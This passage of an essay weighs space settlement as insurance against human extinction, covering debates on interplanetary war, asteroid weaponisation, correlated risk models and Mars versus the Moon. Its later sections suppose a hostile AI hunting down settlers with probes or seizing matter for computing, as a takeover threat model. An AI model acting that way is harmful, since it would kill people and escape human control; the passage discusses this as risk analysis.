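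Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, replied that distance also makes war difficult. An army that crossed between stars would arrive after years of travel, far from its supplies, against defenders who had seen it coming. It would have little to gain, because billions of stars would be undefended. He also objected that people will become more diverse even if they stay on Earth, as they modify their bodies and minds. If diversity leads to war, the argument would justify suppressing it on Earth, where enemies are much easier to reach.

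This answer works well for the stars but less well for the solar system, where settlement would begin. Gottlieb uses a study of the Roman, Mongol, British and Russian empires suggesting that a government can hold together if messages arrive within about three months and armies within about six. Mars is within both limits, but the nearest other star, 4.2 light years away, is far outside them. Settlers on Mars would therefore be close enough for Earth to govern or fight.

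The political scientist Daniel Deudney worries most about this nearer region, which he compares to "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs". One of his examples is asteroid defence. Anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it, and settlers across the solar system could reach many more asteroids. Gottlieb answers that settlers could also intercept asteroids naturally heading for Earth sooner, so the total danger might fall.

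Deudney has the stronger case here on the numbers. Suppose that settlement eliminated the risk of a large asteroid hitting Earth in the next hundred years, which Ord put at one in 120,000, but created a one in 10,000 chance of somebody using one as a weapon. The danger from asteroids would then be 12 times as great as before. Settlement might still be worthwhile for reasons other than asteroid defence.

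New settlements could also add to the risk that all of them share. A reader of the forum argued that each one is another place where somebody might invent something able to destroy the rest. To include this in the formula, suppose the shared risk is 5%, the separate risk is 10%, and each settlement beyond Earth adds a 1% chance of a disaster that kills everyone. Counting Earth as a settlement, the risk of extinction is 6.9% with two settlements and 7.0% with three. With twelve it is 14.9%, slightly higher than if nobody had left Earth. On these assumptions people should build only one or two colonies, though it is unclear who would enforce that limit.

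### Whether settlement would end the dangerous period

Thorstad doubts that existential risk will fall sharply and stay low. Space settlement is one of the main reasons people give for expecting that it will, but he does not think it is a good enough reason.

In his simplest model, a constant risk of 14.5% a century gives humanity an average of about six more centuries. With the figures used earlier, a second settlement raises this to about 16. An unlimited number of settlements raises it only to 19, because the risk shared by all of them is still 5% a century. For humanity to last an average of 10,000 centuries, the shared risk would have to fall to about 0.01% a century, and adding settlements would not reduce it.

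Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, tried to show that the shared risk might become very small. He quotes Ord, who thought the risks of war, disease and tyranny would be somewhat correlated between planets, and the risk from hostile AI almost completely correlated. Rendall doubts the claim about AI, because an AI that spreads by radio needs somebody to receive the message. Some groups would probably leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to protect humanity from extinction, and would refuse all contact. Only a few of them would have to succeed. If 20 settlements each had an independent 5% chance of staying hidden or cut off, the chance that at least one survived would be 64%.

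One reader replied that the AI could send a spacecraft. A probe can already reach Pluto in about ten years, and sending a machine to kill settlers is easier than sending the settlers. Rendall thought an AI would need strange motives to hunt down hermits. The reader answered that people on remote islands on Earth would be in the same position. If an AI would kill the islanders, perhaps to use all available matter for computing, it would have the same reason to go to Pluto.

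Rendall also suggests that some settlements might give up or lose modern technology and survive for a long time at a Neolithic level. This could work on a planet with breathable air, but on Mars it would kill the settlers within hours. A settlement there has to rely on complicated machines and probably a great deal of software, which would be the easiest target for a hostile AI. His argument is more plausible for distant stars than for any place people could settle in the next few centuries, so it does little to show that the dangerous period will end soon.

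### Mars and AI safety

AI safety researchers have made very little use of the idea. As late as October 2019, Rose (2019) asked other effective altruists in *What analysis has been done of space colonization as a cause area?* whether they knew of any existing work on the subject.

Maureen Dowd reported a conversation between Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, in *Vanity Fair* in 2017. Musk told Hassabis that people needed to colonize Mars partly so that they would have somewhere to go if AI turned against humanity. Hassabis replied that the AI would follow them there.

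Another reason is that a self-sufficient city on Mars would almost certainly not be ready by 2040, even if people delayed superintelligence until then, as the AI Futures Project wants. The order also matters because a superintelligence that did what people wanted could help them settle space quickly and more safely, while a colony would do almost nothing to make a superintelligence safe.

Settlement might still attract money that AI safety could not. Gottlieb, following Ord, points out that many people find space inspiring, so money spent on Mars would not necessarily have gone to reducing other risks. Private investors and governments have funded rockets for reasons that have little to do with extinction.

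Musk has since changed his plans. In 2016 he hoped to send people to Mars in 2024. In February 2026 he said that SpaceX had shifted its focus to building a city on the Moon, which he thought might take less than ten years, compared with more than 20 for one on Mars. He still expected to start building a Mars city in five to seven years. As of December 2026, nobody has set foot on Mars, and nobody lives permanently off Earth.

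The Moon is a few days away, so settlers there could get spare parts or be home within a week. That makes a colony easier to start but also easier to leave dependent on Earth. The Moon also has almost no atmosphere, and its nights last about two weeks. Gottlieb chose Mars over the Moon for these reasons, and because Mars has plenty of water ice and some air that settlers could use. A lunar city could be a useful step towards Mars, but it would be a poor substitute for a Martian one as insurance against extinction.

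Musk once wanted Mars as a refuge from rogue AI, but SpaceX, which he founded to get there, now has a division building the kind of AI that worried him.
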